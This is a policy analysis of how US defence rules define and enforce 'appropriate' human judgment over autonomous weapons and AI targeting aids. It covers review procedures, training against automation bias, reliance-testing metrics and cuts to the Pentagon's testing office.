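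The Cove also describes how this might look at 2.47 in the morning. An Australian commander has 90 seconds to approve a target that an ally's model has proposed with a score of 0.94, and the legal adviser gets 30 of those seconds. The commander asks, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" No written procedure covers the question, so the commander makes one up. The author claims to have "been in the room", but one dramatised scene in an opinion article can't show how often this happens. Governments could agree on the wording because it left the question open, and the scene shows a commander having to answer it in 90 seconds.

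### Vague wording as a route to agreement

In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof discusses the benefits of an imprecise standard when its purpose is to regulate new technology through international consensus. Governments that would not agree on how many seconds an operator needs may all accept "meaningful human control" and argue about its content later, when they know more about the weapons.

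Crootof argues for an "interpretive floor" that limits how governments can interpret "meaningful human control". Attackers must already distinguish military targets from civilians, respect proportionality and take feasible precautions, and no interpretation of the phrase should conflict with those duties or undermine them. A government could not, for example, cite human control as a reason to remove software that turns a missile away when it detects civilians.

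The floor rules out some bad interpretations but doesn't settle how much control is enough. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* argues that the phrase has yet to establish a clear and enforceable standard. Crootof's argument also depends on the need for consensus. States may need a loose phrase because none of them can give the others orders, but an army can order its own analysts to follow a precise procedure without negotiating it.

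The British government has also resisted definitions at home. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*, a report on AI in weapon systems. According to UK Defence Journal's *Government cautioned over use of AI in warfare*, one of its main recommendations was that the government adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapon systems. The committee also wanted human control at every stage of a system's life, from design to deployment, according to *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) by Drone Wars, a British group critical of armed drones.

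The UK Government did not adopt a definition in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). Ministers had argued that a narrow one could quickly go out of date and hinder international talks. Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* reports the government's position that caution was already built into its whole approach. Critics told the magazine that the reply merely confirmed a course the government had already chosen. The article also reports that the Lords were split, with some members wanting much more caution and others wanting less restraint so that Britain could get ahead of its adversaries.

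Ministers probably exaggerated the danger that a definition would go out of date, because the American definition of an autonomous weapon has lasted well. Their worry about negotiations is more reasonable, since a country that publishes its own definition gives up some room to compromise. But the committee had asked for a definition of the machine. Britain could adopt one and leave its phrase about the human, "context-appropriate human involvement", as vague as before, much as the United States has done.

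### From the directive to the sergeant

In the American system, several groups of people handle a weapon, such as the drone that searches a road for one type of vehicle, before an operator uses it. Each group can help specify what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means.

The Department of Defense makes the military service that wants the drone responsible for its design. The service is also responsible for the training, the doctrine and the "tactics, techniques, and procedures", which are the detailed instructions for using a piece of equipment.

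Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the plan and must verify seven points. One is that the design will let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment when they plan missions and use the weapon as the service expects. The others include the limits of time and area, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, the plans for testing, and a preliminary legal review.

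Testers then check the drone's hardware and software, try it in realistic conditions, including against an adversary who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. A second senior review comes before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research. The reviewers must now verify that the controls, procedures and training have been shown to allow appropriate judgment, that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly if it misbehaves, and that somebody will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use.

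The service certifies that the drone's operators have been trained. The regional commander may use the drone only in ways consistent with its design, testing, procedures and approval. Rules of engagement narrow its use further, and the colonel's orders add more limits. By the time the sergeant launches it, "appropriate" might mean that the drone can operate for six hours along one stretch of road and attack only one type of vehicle, with no strikes within 200 metres of the market and someone watching the video after dark.

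So the content does get supplied, and much of the procedure for supplying it is firm, more so than it used to be. Scharre (2023), in the line-by-line commentary *Noteworthy*, explains that the 2012 directive outlined a review process without making clear how to start one or whom to ask. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted that directive and now works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The 2023 version names the office that receives requests and adds a full-page flowchart for working out whether a weapon needs senior review. If staff find that it doesn't, they must document that finding.

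The 2023 version also created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which advises the services on whether a weapon needs review and helps them deal with likely problems. Its members come from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. The group supports the senior officials but makes no decisions. Klare, who has followed the directive for the Arms Control Association, told Breaking Defense that the earlier version was more ambiguous and that the new one "makes it easier" for project managers, who know what criteria they must satisfy.

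An official can use the flowchart to find out whether the drone needs a review, but it doesn't help them decide whether six hours is too long to let the drone choose its own targets. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for missing an opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text. The reviewers must agree that the drone allows appropriate judgment, but the directive doesn't require them to write down what they took "appropriate" to mean.

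The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need". Any one of the reviewing officials can now request a waiver, whereas the 2012 wording implied that all of them had to request it. Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against enemy equipment don't need senior review. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" it.

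In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told the same outlet that no weapon had yet had to undergo the senior review. When campaigners asked about past reviews in early 2023, officials said they could not comment on specific weapons. The written procedure is clear, but the public has almost no evidence of how reviewers apply its central phrase.

### From the ethics principles to the analyst

The warehouse program skips most of these steps, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapons.

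| Step | Drone over the road | Warehouse program |
|---|---|---|
| Governing policy | Directive 3000.09 and the AI ethics principles | The AI ethics principles |
| Senior review | Before development and before fielding, unless exempt or waived | None under the directive |
| Testing | The directive lists what testers and reviewers must establish | The principles call for testing within defined uses |
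| Instructions for the user | The service must write them and review them periodically | The principles do not require any |
| The attack | Law of war, rules of engagement and commander's orders | Law of war, rules of engagement and commander's orders |
| The user | A sergeant with certified training | An analyst with whatever guidance the headquarters provides |

In both columns, whoever orders the strike on the warehouse must follow the rules of engagement, and staff must estimate the civilian harm by the established method. Somebody still has to settle what an analyst does with a score of 0.87 before the file goes to the commander. A headquarters can write that procedure, and some probably have. Where none exists, the analyst has only a general principle about "judgment and care" to go on.

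MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon requires reviewers to check AI-written code for security vulnerabilities, safety implications, logical errors and subtle bugs, among other things, before the code goes into one of its programs. The ethics principles contain no such list for checking a target that AI proposes.

A headquarters that wanted help writing its own rule on human judgment might struggle to get it. Officials in the Government Accountability Office's review said better access to staff who knew the responsible-AI guidelines would help them, according to KJZZ. The auditors recommended that the Pentagon define more clearly the responsibilities and meeting schedule of the office that oversees this work. The working group for weapons, at least, has a published list of its tasks and members.

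NSPM-11 could fill part of the gap. In it, the White House gave officials 120 days to produce standard methods for testing national-security AI and a curriculum for the people who use it. Both cover AI in general, so they should apply to decision aids. They would strengthen testing and training, but somebody would still have to write the analyst's instructions.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

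Joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how the American armed forces decide what to strike, would be a natural place for those instructions. Bloomberg described the April 2026 revision in an article that NDTV republished. The document is unclassified, but the newest public edition dates from 2018.

A new chapter on the future of targeting foresees AI that initiates actions while a person monitors it, which would put the person "on the loop" instead of "in the loop". The doctrine also acknowledges that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas". It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" to deal with them but, according to Bloomberg, doesn't provide any.

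The military's own doctrine writers have concluded that AI-assisted decisions need unambiguous guidelines, but they have left others to write them. This makes it harder to defend open wording as a settled policy. Bloomberg mentions the coming update of Directive 3000.09, which could supply such guidelines for weapons but, unless its scope changes, not for the warehouse program.

Other passages are more cautious. An appendix warns that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking", and the doctrine makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever tools they use. It also suggests that AI could compare data from several platforms to corroborate a target. That might catch mistakes, but as with the two-source order, the confirmation may not be independent.

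A Pentagon official replied to Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. These statements can be consistent with the doctrine if the official was describing current practice and the new chapter describes the future.

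In the reply, however, the official promised a human in the loop only for "critical operational decisions" and did not define them. Approving a strike must be one. Sending a drone to photograph a building or moving that building up a list of candidate targets might not be, though both affect which targets the commander sees.

### Where delegation fails

No one in the chain of command is obliged to turn "judgment and care" into written instructions for the warehouse program. A colonel who never tells the analysts how to check the program's proposals breaks none of the ethics principles, and the analysts will settle into some habit anyway.

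The Pentagon requires written reasons for some decisions. On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of anti-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials must provide a signed explanation for any request they reject. The article mentions no such requirement for approvals. If officials have to explain only their rejections, they will probably reject fewer requests.

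Without written instructions, units are likely to check targets differently. Suppose two headquarters each receive 100 proposed targets from the same program, ten of them wrong. Analysts at the first look for an independent source. They catch six of the wrong targets, reject five sound ones by mistake, and pass on 89, of which four are wrong. Analysts at the second glance at the program's own images, catch one wrong target and pass on 99, of which nine are wrong. The error rate among targets passed on is 4.5 per cent at the first headquarters and 9.1 per cent at the second, and both commanders can describe their checks as appropriate.

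The difference might be justified, for instance if the second headquarters is under rocket fire. But if neither colonel has written anything down, their general will find it hard to tell whether the second is responding to danger or has got used to hurrying. The Cove's article urges units to draft their own procedures while they wait for doctrine, which would at least give the general something to compare. It predicts that commanders will otherwise improvise, and that the army will "find out later whether they invented the right one".

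A headquarters can also replace approval with monitoring without changing the policy. Suppose the program proposes 500 targets a day and the officer on duty fails to look at 25 of them. Those 25 stay where they are if an officer must approve each target before it moves to the next stage, but they move on if every target advances unless an officer objects.

A commander could make this change by altering a software setting, and could argue that watching 500 targets and stopping the doubtful ones is an appropriate level of judgment. If the program ordered fire unless somebody objected, it would come much closer to the definition of an autonomous weapon, and the senior reviews might apply. Smaller steps, such as letting it send out drone flights or draft strike orders on its own, would probably leave it outside the directive.

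Commanders have less freedom to do this with weapons. If a supervised gun was exempt from senior review because it defends a base, a regional commander needs the senior officials' approval to let it run unsupervised or to use it in another way that the exemptions don't cover. The directive places no such restriction on the warehouse program.

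## Can people be trained to an undefined standard?

A colonel who has no time to write a checking procedure could send the analysts on a course instead. Critics of undefined wording doubt that a course would help, because the instructors would not know what to teach.

Rifle training shows what they think is missing. To qualify, an American soldier fires at 40 pop-up targets and must hit at least 23. The instructor can describe what a trained soldier does, the army has set a pass mark, and each target drops when hit, so the soldier knows at once which shots missed. A trainee analyst might spend four minutes on the warehouse file, check the date of each image and pass the file to the legal adviser. The instructor cannot tell from "appropriate levels of judgment and care" whether four minutes was enough, whether the analyst should have looked for another source, or how many files a trainee may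 get wrong and still qualify.

Deveraux (2026) makes a version of this argument about autonomous weapons in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph. He counts the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times in Directive 3000.09. He thinks the directive guides the development of these weapons well enough but is too ambiguous to guide their use. He wants the department to list what a commander must do before launching an autonomous weapon, so that completing the list counts as appropriate judgment.

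Training comes first in Deveraux's proposal, and he doesn't claim that vagueness makes it impossible. He would put one army school in charge of it and certify operators much as the army certifies joint fires observers, the soldiers who call in artillery and help direct air strikes. Observers study in a classroom and then carry out simulated missions in front of an evaluator. Under his proposal, a trained and certified staff would meet the requirement for appropriate judgment by planning a lawful attack with the weapon, so the course would help define the standard. Nadibaidze and colleagues also recommend training, alongside practical guidance, so that people assess a decision aid's output critically.

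The directive requires the services to train commanders and operators to understand what a weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. An instructor can test a sergeant on how often a drone mistakes a bus for a lorry in heavy rain. But the directive does not specify how sure a colonel should be, before launch, that no bus will stop on a given road.

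### How armed forces teach standards

American rules of engagement allow troops to defend themselves against someone who shows "hostile intent", meaning a threat of imminent force. The definition doesn't specify how fast a car must approach a checkpoint before it counts as a threat. Instructors can teach the term with invented cases, such as a car that speeds up 80 metres from the barrier, and have the trainee decide what to do. The instructor then changes one fact at a time: night has fallen, a lorry hides the warning sign, a child is sitting in the back. Afterwards they discuss what the trainee noticed, did and should have done.

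In 1994 the US Army lawyer Mark Martins argued that the army relied too heavily on written rules of engagement and too little on practice. He thought soldiers under stress fall back on what they have rehearsed. He proposed four principles short enough to memorise: return fire, anticipate attack, measure the amount of force, and use deadly force only to protect lives and property that the commander has designated. "Return fire" is close to a rule, but "measure the amount of force" is a standard, and soldiers learn what it means by working through examples.

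So instructors can describe good performance through cases, and give feedback by discussing them, without defining the term. But the method is only as good as the instructor's judgment. A trainee whom one captain praised for firing at the car might have failed under another.

### How far trained officers agree

Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement about proportionality in *Unreliable Protection* (2020). They presented two wartime scenarios and asked participants how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each. The participants were 289 academic experts, 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 members of the American public, according to the Canadian Friends of the Hebrew University (CFHU).

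The officers and academics understood the principle in the abstract and, unlike the public, adjusted their answers to the facts that ought to matter. Yet neither group came reasonably close to agreement. The Israel Democracy Institute reports that the Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than the American officers.

People can respond to the right facts and still disagree. One officer might accept three civilian deaths to destroy a launcher that is about to fire and none to destroy a supply lorry. Another might accept 20 for the launcher and five for the lorry. Both allow more harm for the more urgent target, but if staff expect the strike on the launcher to kill ten civilians, the first officer will refuse it and the second will approve it.

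A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, concludes that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, the branch of philosophy that starts from what a person of good character would do. An army could try to train officers that way, but somebody would still have to decide which officers had passed.

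Personal views may explain some of the disagreement. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2024), 331 lawyers and legal academics judged the proportionality of targeted killings. Their judgments changed with the relevant facts but also correlated strongly with their ideological preferences.

This is good evidence that expertise doesn't bring agreement. It is weaker evidence about training, because Statman and colleagues compared professions and did not assign anyone to a course. The officers also answered a questionnaire without the legal advisers and commander's guidance they would have had in a headquarters. And there is no established answer to how many civilian deaths destroying a launcher would justify, whereas whether a warehouse contains launchers is a question of fact. Most of the analyst's work concerns questions of fact, so practice should bring analysts closer to agreement than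 it brings commanders weighing civilian deaths.

### Teaching people to check a machine

Psychologists have tried several ways of reducing automation bias. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with a decision aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training looked up more of the information they needed to verify its advice. Participants who followed a false diagnosis had usually checked least. Seeing failures in training reduced the risk but did not remove it.

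In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey studied a different failure, also with 24 participants. During training, some saw the system miss faults and raise no alarm, while the others were only told that failures might occur. The first group later relied less on the alarm and overlooked fewer faults, but was no better at catching a wrong diagnosis.

Analysts seem to learn only about the kind of mistake they have seen. After seeing the warehouse program miss a real launcher store, they may start searching the map themselves, yet still believe the program when it labels a bakery as a launcher store. A course would need to include both kinds of mistake.

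Instructions can help as well. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, people using an automated aid showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In another experiment from the same year, Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss problems that the automation had failed to flag. Two-person crews did no better than people working alone, so adding a second analyst to the warehouse file may achieve little if both rely on the program.

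*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review Manzey co-wrote, is more pessimistic. It concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. Much of this is compatible with the experiments, because training can make a mistake rarer without preventing it, and practice with an aid that is nearly always right mainly teaches people to trust it.

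The timing and number of failures matter too. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether that failure was their first or second. Failures affected people more than correct advice did. If that holds for analysts, a few well-chosen mistakes by the aid during training could offset a long run of sound recommendations. The researchers also suspected that some people looked at the evidence against the aid's advice without taking it in. An order to view the latest image would not help an analyst who did the same.

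General lessons about AI may be less useful. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent for those who received sound advice throughout. The training did not fully protect doctors from bad advice, but the trial can't show how much worse they would have done without it, since all of them had taken the course.

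The Berlin samples were small, and people who catch a planted fault in a laboratory may be less alert after three months of night shifts. Even so, the experiments weaken the critics' claim. The researchers knew which advice was wrong, so they could teach people to check an aid and measure whether they improved without defining "appropriate" reliance.

### What a missing definition prevents

Suppose two analysts each review 100 proposed targets in an exercise, and ten of the targets are wrong. One analyst catches eight of the wrong targets but also rejects 20 sound ones. The other catches five and rejects three sound ones. Both can improve by studying their mistakes. But the instructor cannot tell which of them has reached an appropriate level of judgment without deciding how many sound targets the army should give up to avoid striking one wrong target.

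An instructor could score analysts by counting how often they wrongly follow an automated aid, but somebody would still have to choose the number of errors that means a fail. The NASA report *Automation* counted these errors for participants in a study of two-person crews, from none to six.

If each headquarters chooses its own number, its certificates will mean little elsewhere. A general who learns that 95 per cent of analysts passed at one headquarters and 70 per cent at another won't know whether the first has better analysts or an easier test. An analyst who moves between them may have to relearn what is acceptable.

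The army could solve this by having one school set a pass mark for everyone, without changing the directive or the ethics principles. For weapons, Deveraux suggests the Fires Center of Excellence, which trains the army's artillery.

A precise pass mark can also be set for the wrong job. AFCEA (2026), an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. He said the Fires Center teaches that a fire support coordination cell handles 13 or 14 targets a day, while American forces in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, handled "more than 1,000 a day". His total of 13,000 in 38 days averages about 342 a day, not 1,000, and the comparison is rough because several cells may have shared the work. But even 342 a day is about 25 times what the school teaches for one cell. Analysts who qualified at the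 slower pace might not have practised the hurried checks that the war required.

### Planting errors in exercises

A decision aid makes realistic practice easy to set up. An instructor can take 40 target files and alter eight of them, for example by giving an old image a new date or removing a note about a bakery. At ten minutes per file, an analyst can finish the set in under seven hours, with eight chances to catch an error and 32 to reject a sound target by mistake. The instructor can go through every answer the same afternoon, whereas in real operations the analyst might never learn whether a warehouse held launchers.

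It is harder to give the colonel feedback on the drone that searches the road. The colonel makes one judgment about six hours of traffic, and the result depends partly on luck. A careless plan may work because no bus comes along, and a careful one may fail because a bus breaks down beside the target. The colonel would have to plan many missions before seeing a pattern in the results. A simulator can run each mission in seconds, but it is only useful if its traffic behaves like real traffic. An instructor training the analyst, by contrast, can use the same screen and the same kind of file as in daily work.

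The instructor also has to choose how many errors to plant. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Analysts who do well in an exercise where a fifth of the files contain errors may therefore miss a much larger share of the errors when they are rare.

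Airports deal with this by planting errors during ordinary work. Software inserts an image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, then notifies the screener straight afterwards that it was a test. A headquarters could similarly slip false targets into an analyst's queue, but it would need a reliable way to remove them before a file reached the commander. If one target in 50 were planted, these tests would take up about 2 per cent of the analyst's time. Planted errors also need to resemble the current model's mistakes, so instructors would have to prepare new ones when the supplier changed the model.

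A course that rewards analysts only for catching errors could teach them to reject too much. The Australian trainees whom researchers had warned about faulty labels seem to have benefited little from the correct ones either. Instructors can avoid this by also scoring analysts on the targets they wrongly reject.

### The American AI curriculum

In NSPM-11, the White House ordered the director of national intelligence and the secretary of war to produce an "AI for National Security Curriculum" by 3 October 2026. The curriculum has to train people to use AI systems "in accordance with applicable guidance" and keep them informed about what current AI can and cannot do. The government does not seem to have published it, though the memorandum does not require publication.

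The course is for relevant staff across the military and the intelligence agencies, so it covers more people than the weapons directive. Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the directive applies only to the Department of Defense, not to the CIA.

The Pentagon seems to take AI training seriously. *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports one change in training, but the change concerns the cybersecurity workforce and gives little idea of what targeting analysts will learn.

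The order bases the course on whatever guidance exists. The new weapons directive and the new policy on AI in national security systems were due 30 days before the curriculum, so course designers were supposed to have both. If the only standard in the guidance for decision aids is still "appropriate levels of judgment and care", instructors can teach analysts which mistakes a program tends to make and have them practise catching planted errors. But instructors will have to choose the pass mark themselves, and the Army and the CIA may choose different marks.

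## Can an undefined standard be tested?

Testers need a pass mark as much as instructors do. To test body armour for American police, a laboratory fires a specified bullet at a vest mounted on a block of clay and measures the dent in the clay. The vest fails if the bullet gets through or the dent is deeper than 44 millimetres. The test has something to measure, conditions that resemble a shooting, and a threshold. To set that threshold, someone had to decide how hard a blow the wearer should have to take.

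Critics of undefined wording doubt that anyone can run such a test for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In its commentary on NSPM-11, the Council on Foreign Relations makes the general point that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it". For a decision aid such as the warehouse program, testers can find something to measure and set up realistic conditions without defining "appropriate", but they can't choose a threshold without deciding what the word requires.

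### Measuring reliance on a decision aid

Over-reliance on a decision aid is the share of its wrong outputs that people accept, and under-reliance is the share of its right outputs that they reject. Both would be zero if reliance were perfect.

Suppose testers give analysts 200 of the warehouse program's recommendations, having already established which are right.

| Recommendation | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
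|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Wrong | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The analysts make the correct decision in 164 cases: the 152 right recommendations they accept and the 12 wrong ones they reject. Their joint accuracy with the program is 82 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the program alone. A supplier could advertise this as proof that people and software do better together, even though the analysts accepted 28 of the program's 40 errors, an over-reliance rate of 70 per cent. Under-reliance is only 5 per cent. Almost 16 per cent of the 180 buildings the analysts forwarded were not launcher stores.

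Even the two-point improvement could easily be luck. The analysts corrected 12 of the program's errors and introduced eight of their own, and 20 tosses of a coin will give 12 or more heads about one time in four.

Accepting a wrong recommendation doesn't always mean the analyst trusted the program too much, since they might have made the same mistake without it. In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a method that accounts for this. People give their own answer before they see the advice. When the two differ, researchers count how often people who were wrong switch to the right advice, and how often people who were right keep their answer despite wrong advice.

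If the analysts had already misjudged 15 of the 28 buildings on their own, the program misled them about only 13. The headquarters might then need better images as well as more suspicion of the software. Whose mistake came first makes no difference to the people in those buildings, so testers should report the plain over-reliance figure too. Asking analysts to answer before they see the program's output also changes the task, because in ordinary work they see its box around the building straight away.

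### Realistic conditions and enough errors

Testers can copy most of the conditions from the headquarters' normal working day, including the screen, the number of files per shift and the usual age of the images. They can add some decoys and run part of the exercise at the end of a night shift. They should also have some analysts work without the program, because 82 per cent accuracy with it is a poor result if the same analysts reach 85 per cent without it.

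Establishing the right answers is harder. Armed forces don't always find out what was in a warehouse, and they probably find out more often about buildings they struck than about those they left alone. A test based only on strike records would contain few of the sound targets that analysts wrongly rejected. Testers could add cases that later evidence settled, or stage some on a training range.

Testers also need enough errors. With 40, the 95 per cent confidence interval for over-reliance runs from about 56 to 84 per cent. If testers repeated the exercise many times with fresh errors, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would include the true rate. These analysts would clearly fail if the limit were 50 per cent and clearly pass if it were 90, but the test couldn't show whether they met a limit of 65 per cent.

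Narrowing the interval to plus or minus five percentage points would take about 320 errors, which means about 1,600 recommendations. At ten minutes each, that is roughly 270 hours of work. The calculation also treats every error as an independent trial, so if five analysts did all the work and one accepted everything, the result would be less certain than the interval implies.

A more accurate program takes longer to test. If only 2 per cent of its recommendations are wrong, analysts have to review 2,000 to encounter 40 errors. Planting extra errors saves time but probably makes the analysts seem better at catching errors than they would be in normal use, since people miss more mistakes when mistakes are rare.

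The test result may also soon be out of date. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* distinguishes static systems, which learn from fixed data, from systems that keep learning after deployment. Developers can measure a static system in known scenarios and find its weaknesses. A system that keeps learning may behave differently once it meets conditions that the test didn't include, and an enemy can use camouflage or deception to distort what it learns. After months of correct recommendations, the same analysts may also be less alert than they were during the test.

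### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the same analysts become more cautious. They now reject 28 of the 40 wrong recommendations, but also 44 of the 160 right ones.

| Measure | Original analysts | More cautious analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 70% | 30% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 27.5% |
| Joint accuracy | 82% | 72% |
| Wrong buildings passed on | 28 | 12 |
| Sound targets lost | 8 | 44 |

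Joint accuracy falls by ten points, yet many people would prefer the second result. Caution keeps 16 wrong buildings off the commander's list, but it also keeps off 36 real launcher stores. Caution is worthwhile if listing a wrong building is more than 2.25 times as bad as missing a real store. The ratio between those two harms could be much higher when the program is searching a crowded town, and lower when the launchers are firing at a crowded town.

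No exercise can measure that ratio, because it depends on how much harm to one group is acceptable to prevent harm to another. Testers can work out the consequences of each threshold, but they have no special authority to choose between them. The supplier has an interest in a lenient limit. The colonel knows the local danger but is under pressure to produce targets. The secretary of war could set a maximum for the whole department and let regional commanders set stricter ones, or Congress could require the secretary to choose a number and report the results.

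Civil aviation shows how guidance can put a number on a vague standard. American regulations require the most catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable", which official guidance interprets as about one in a billion flight hours. The regulator can revise the guidance without changing the regulation. "Appropriate" could likewise stay in Pentagon policy while a separate document set limits for each use of a decision aid. These limits would be less dependable than those in aviation, because it is much harder to estimate how often a tired analyst will fail than how often a valve will.

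### What American policy requires

For weapons, Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous checks of hardware and software as well as realistic testing, and it now requires them however the Pentagon buys the weapon. It also makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, expects this to help answer how safe a weapon must be before officials approve it. The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. Under Pentagon policy, officials therefore already have to decide how many mistakes by a machine are tolerable.

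No such threshold applies to the human, although senior reviewers must verify before a weapon is fielded that it allows appropriate judgment. Suppose that in trials with the drone over the road, sergeants stop 17 of 20 staged mistakes in time. The reviewers would still have to decide, without guidance from the directive, whether 17 was enough.

One testing requirement is also weaker than it was. The 2012 text required testing to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 text requires "sufficient confidence". The new wording is more realistic, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in battle, but reviewers now have to interpret another undefined word, "sufficient".

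The warehouse program is outside the directive, but the "reliable" principle in the Pentagon's AI ethics principles calls for testing it within defined uses throughout its life. This testing covers the software's safety, security and effectiveness, so testers could record that the program was right 80 per cent of the time without looking at what analysts did when it was wrong.

The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the Government Accountability Office's October report on responsible AI. The department's 2022 plan for putting its ethics principles into practice contains 64 efforts. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that auditors found 29 of them were incomplete in April. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025,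 partly because its organisers were busy with guidance on generative AI. Officials in four parts of the department told the auditors that more collaboration could have helped with problems they had during that gap. The Pentagon agreed to give the council clearer duties and address a staff shortage, but KJZZ reports that it had done neither by 22 October.

NSPM-11 could improve matters. In it, the White House ordered the director of national intelligence and the secretary of war, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, to submit standard methods for testing AI by 3 October 2026. The president's science adviser and the national cyber director then review the methods, which will be published "where appropriate", so the public may never see some of them. The methods must cover high-security AI systems but aren't limited to them, so the order should also cover the warehouse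 program. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes the methods more narrowly, as standards for "high-security AI systems".

It is less clear that the methods will cover the analyst. The memorandum defines reliability as a system's ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", and its definitions of robustness, steerability and controllability also describe the system. Its general passage on testing lists confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. A program could score well on all five while its users accepted 70 per cent of its errors. The memorandum also calls for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. A range would be a good place to test analysts and software together, but the order does not require it.

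The Council on Foreign Relations goes further, calling for independent evaluation and benchmarks, along with the staff and computing power to run them. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology comes closer to addressing how people and machines perform together. He told Military Times that good testing helps operators understand a system's strengths and limitations, and that service members need to recognise when it may be wrong to delegate a decision to it. That would be useful, but operators who understand a program's limits may still fail to act on them. An analyst may know that the program confuses bakeries with launcher stores and still approve a bakery as a target at the end of a long shift. Testers therefore have to watch people work as well as ask them what they know.

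### Fewer people to oversee the tests

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently assesses for the Pentagon whether weapons work under realistic conditions. Directive 3000.09 makes it responsible for the standards for testing autonomous weapons this way, and for rules on collecting data once the weapons are in use. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. According to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025), he said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work there, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

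Reports differ on the size of the cut because some start from the 82 civilians in post before the order and others from the 126 authorised civilian positions. The reduction to 30 was 63 per cent by the first count and 76 per cent by the second. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) adds that staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. Over a year, the number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173, with some having finished testing or been cancelled. Even so, the number of programs per authorised civilian post rose from about two, with 126 posts, to almost six, with the 30 that Hegseth allowed.

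GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that staff said they now had more programs to assess, or programs in fields they did not know well, and that this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. The auditors did not identify a weapon that had done so. The staff also worried that the armed services could use a fast-track purchasing route, the "middle tier of acquisition", to avoid some tests. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such projects, according to Military Times. The directive promises rigorous testing by any route, but that promise means less if few fast-track projects are independently checked.

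Rank also matters, because a junior official may find it harder to tell a general that a test was too easy. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a letter to Hegseth that quotes the auditors on the loss of senior civilians, who had put the testing office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programs.

The office has also taken its annual reports off its public website. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), a defence official said that adversaries could use AI to build a detailed picture of American weaknesses from the reports. Critics see the removal as another attempt to escape oversight. The official's worry is reasonable for a list of conditions in which a drone fails, but an overall score would help an enemy much less. If neither is published, outsiders cannot tell whether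 the Pentagon's idea of acceptable performance is changing.

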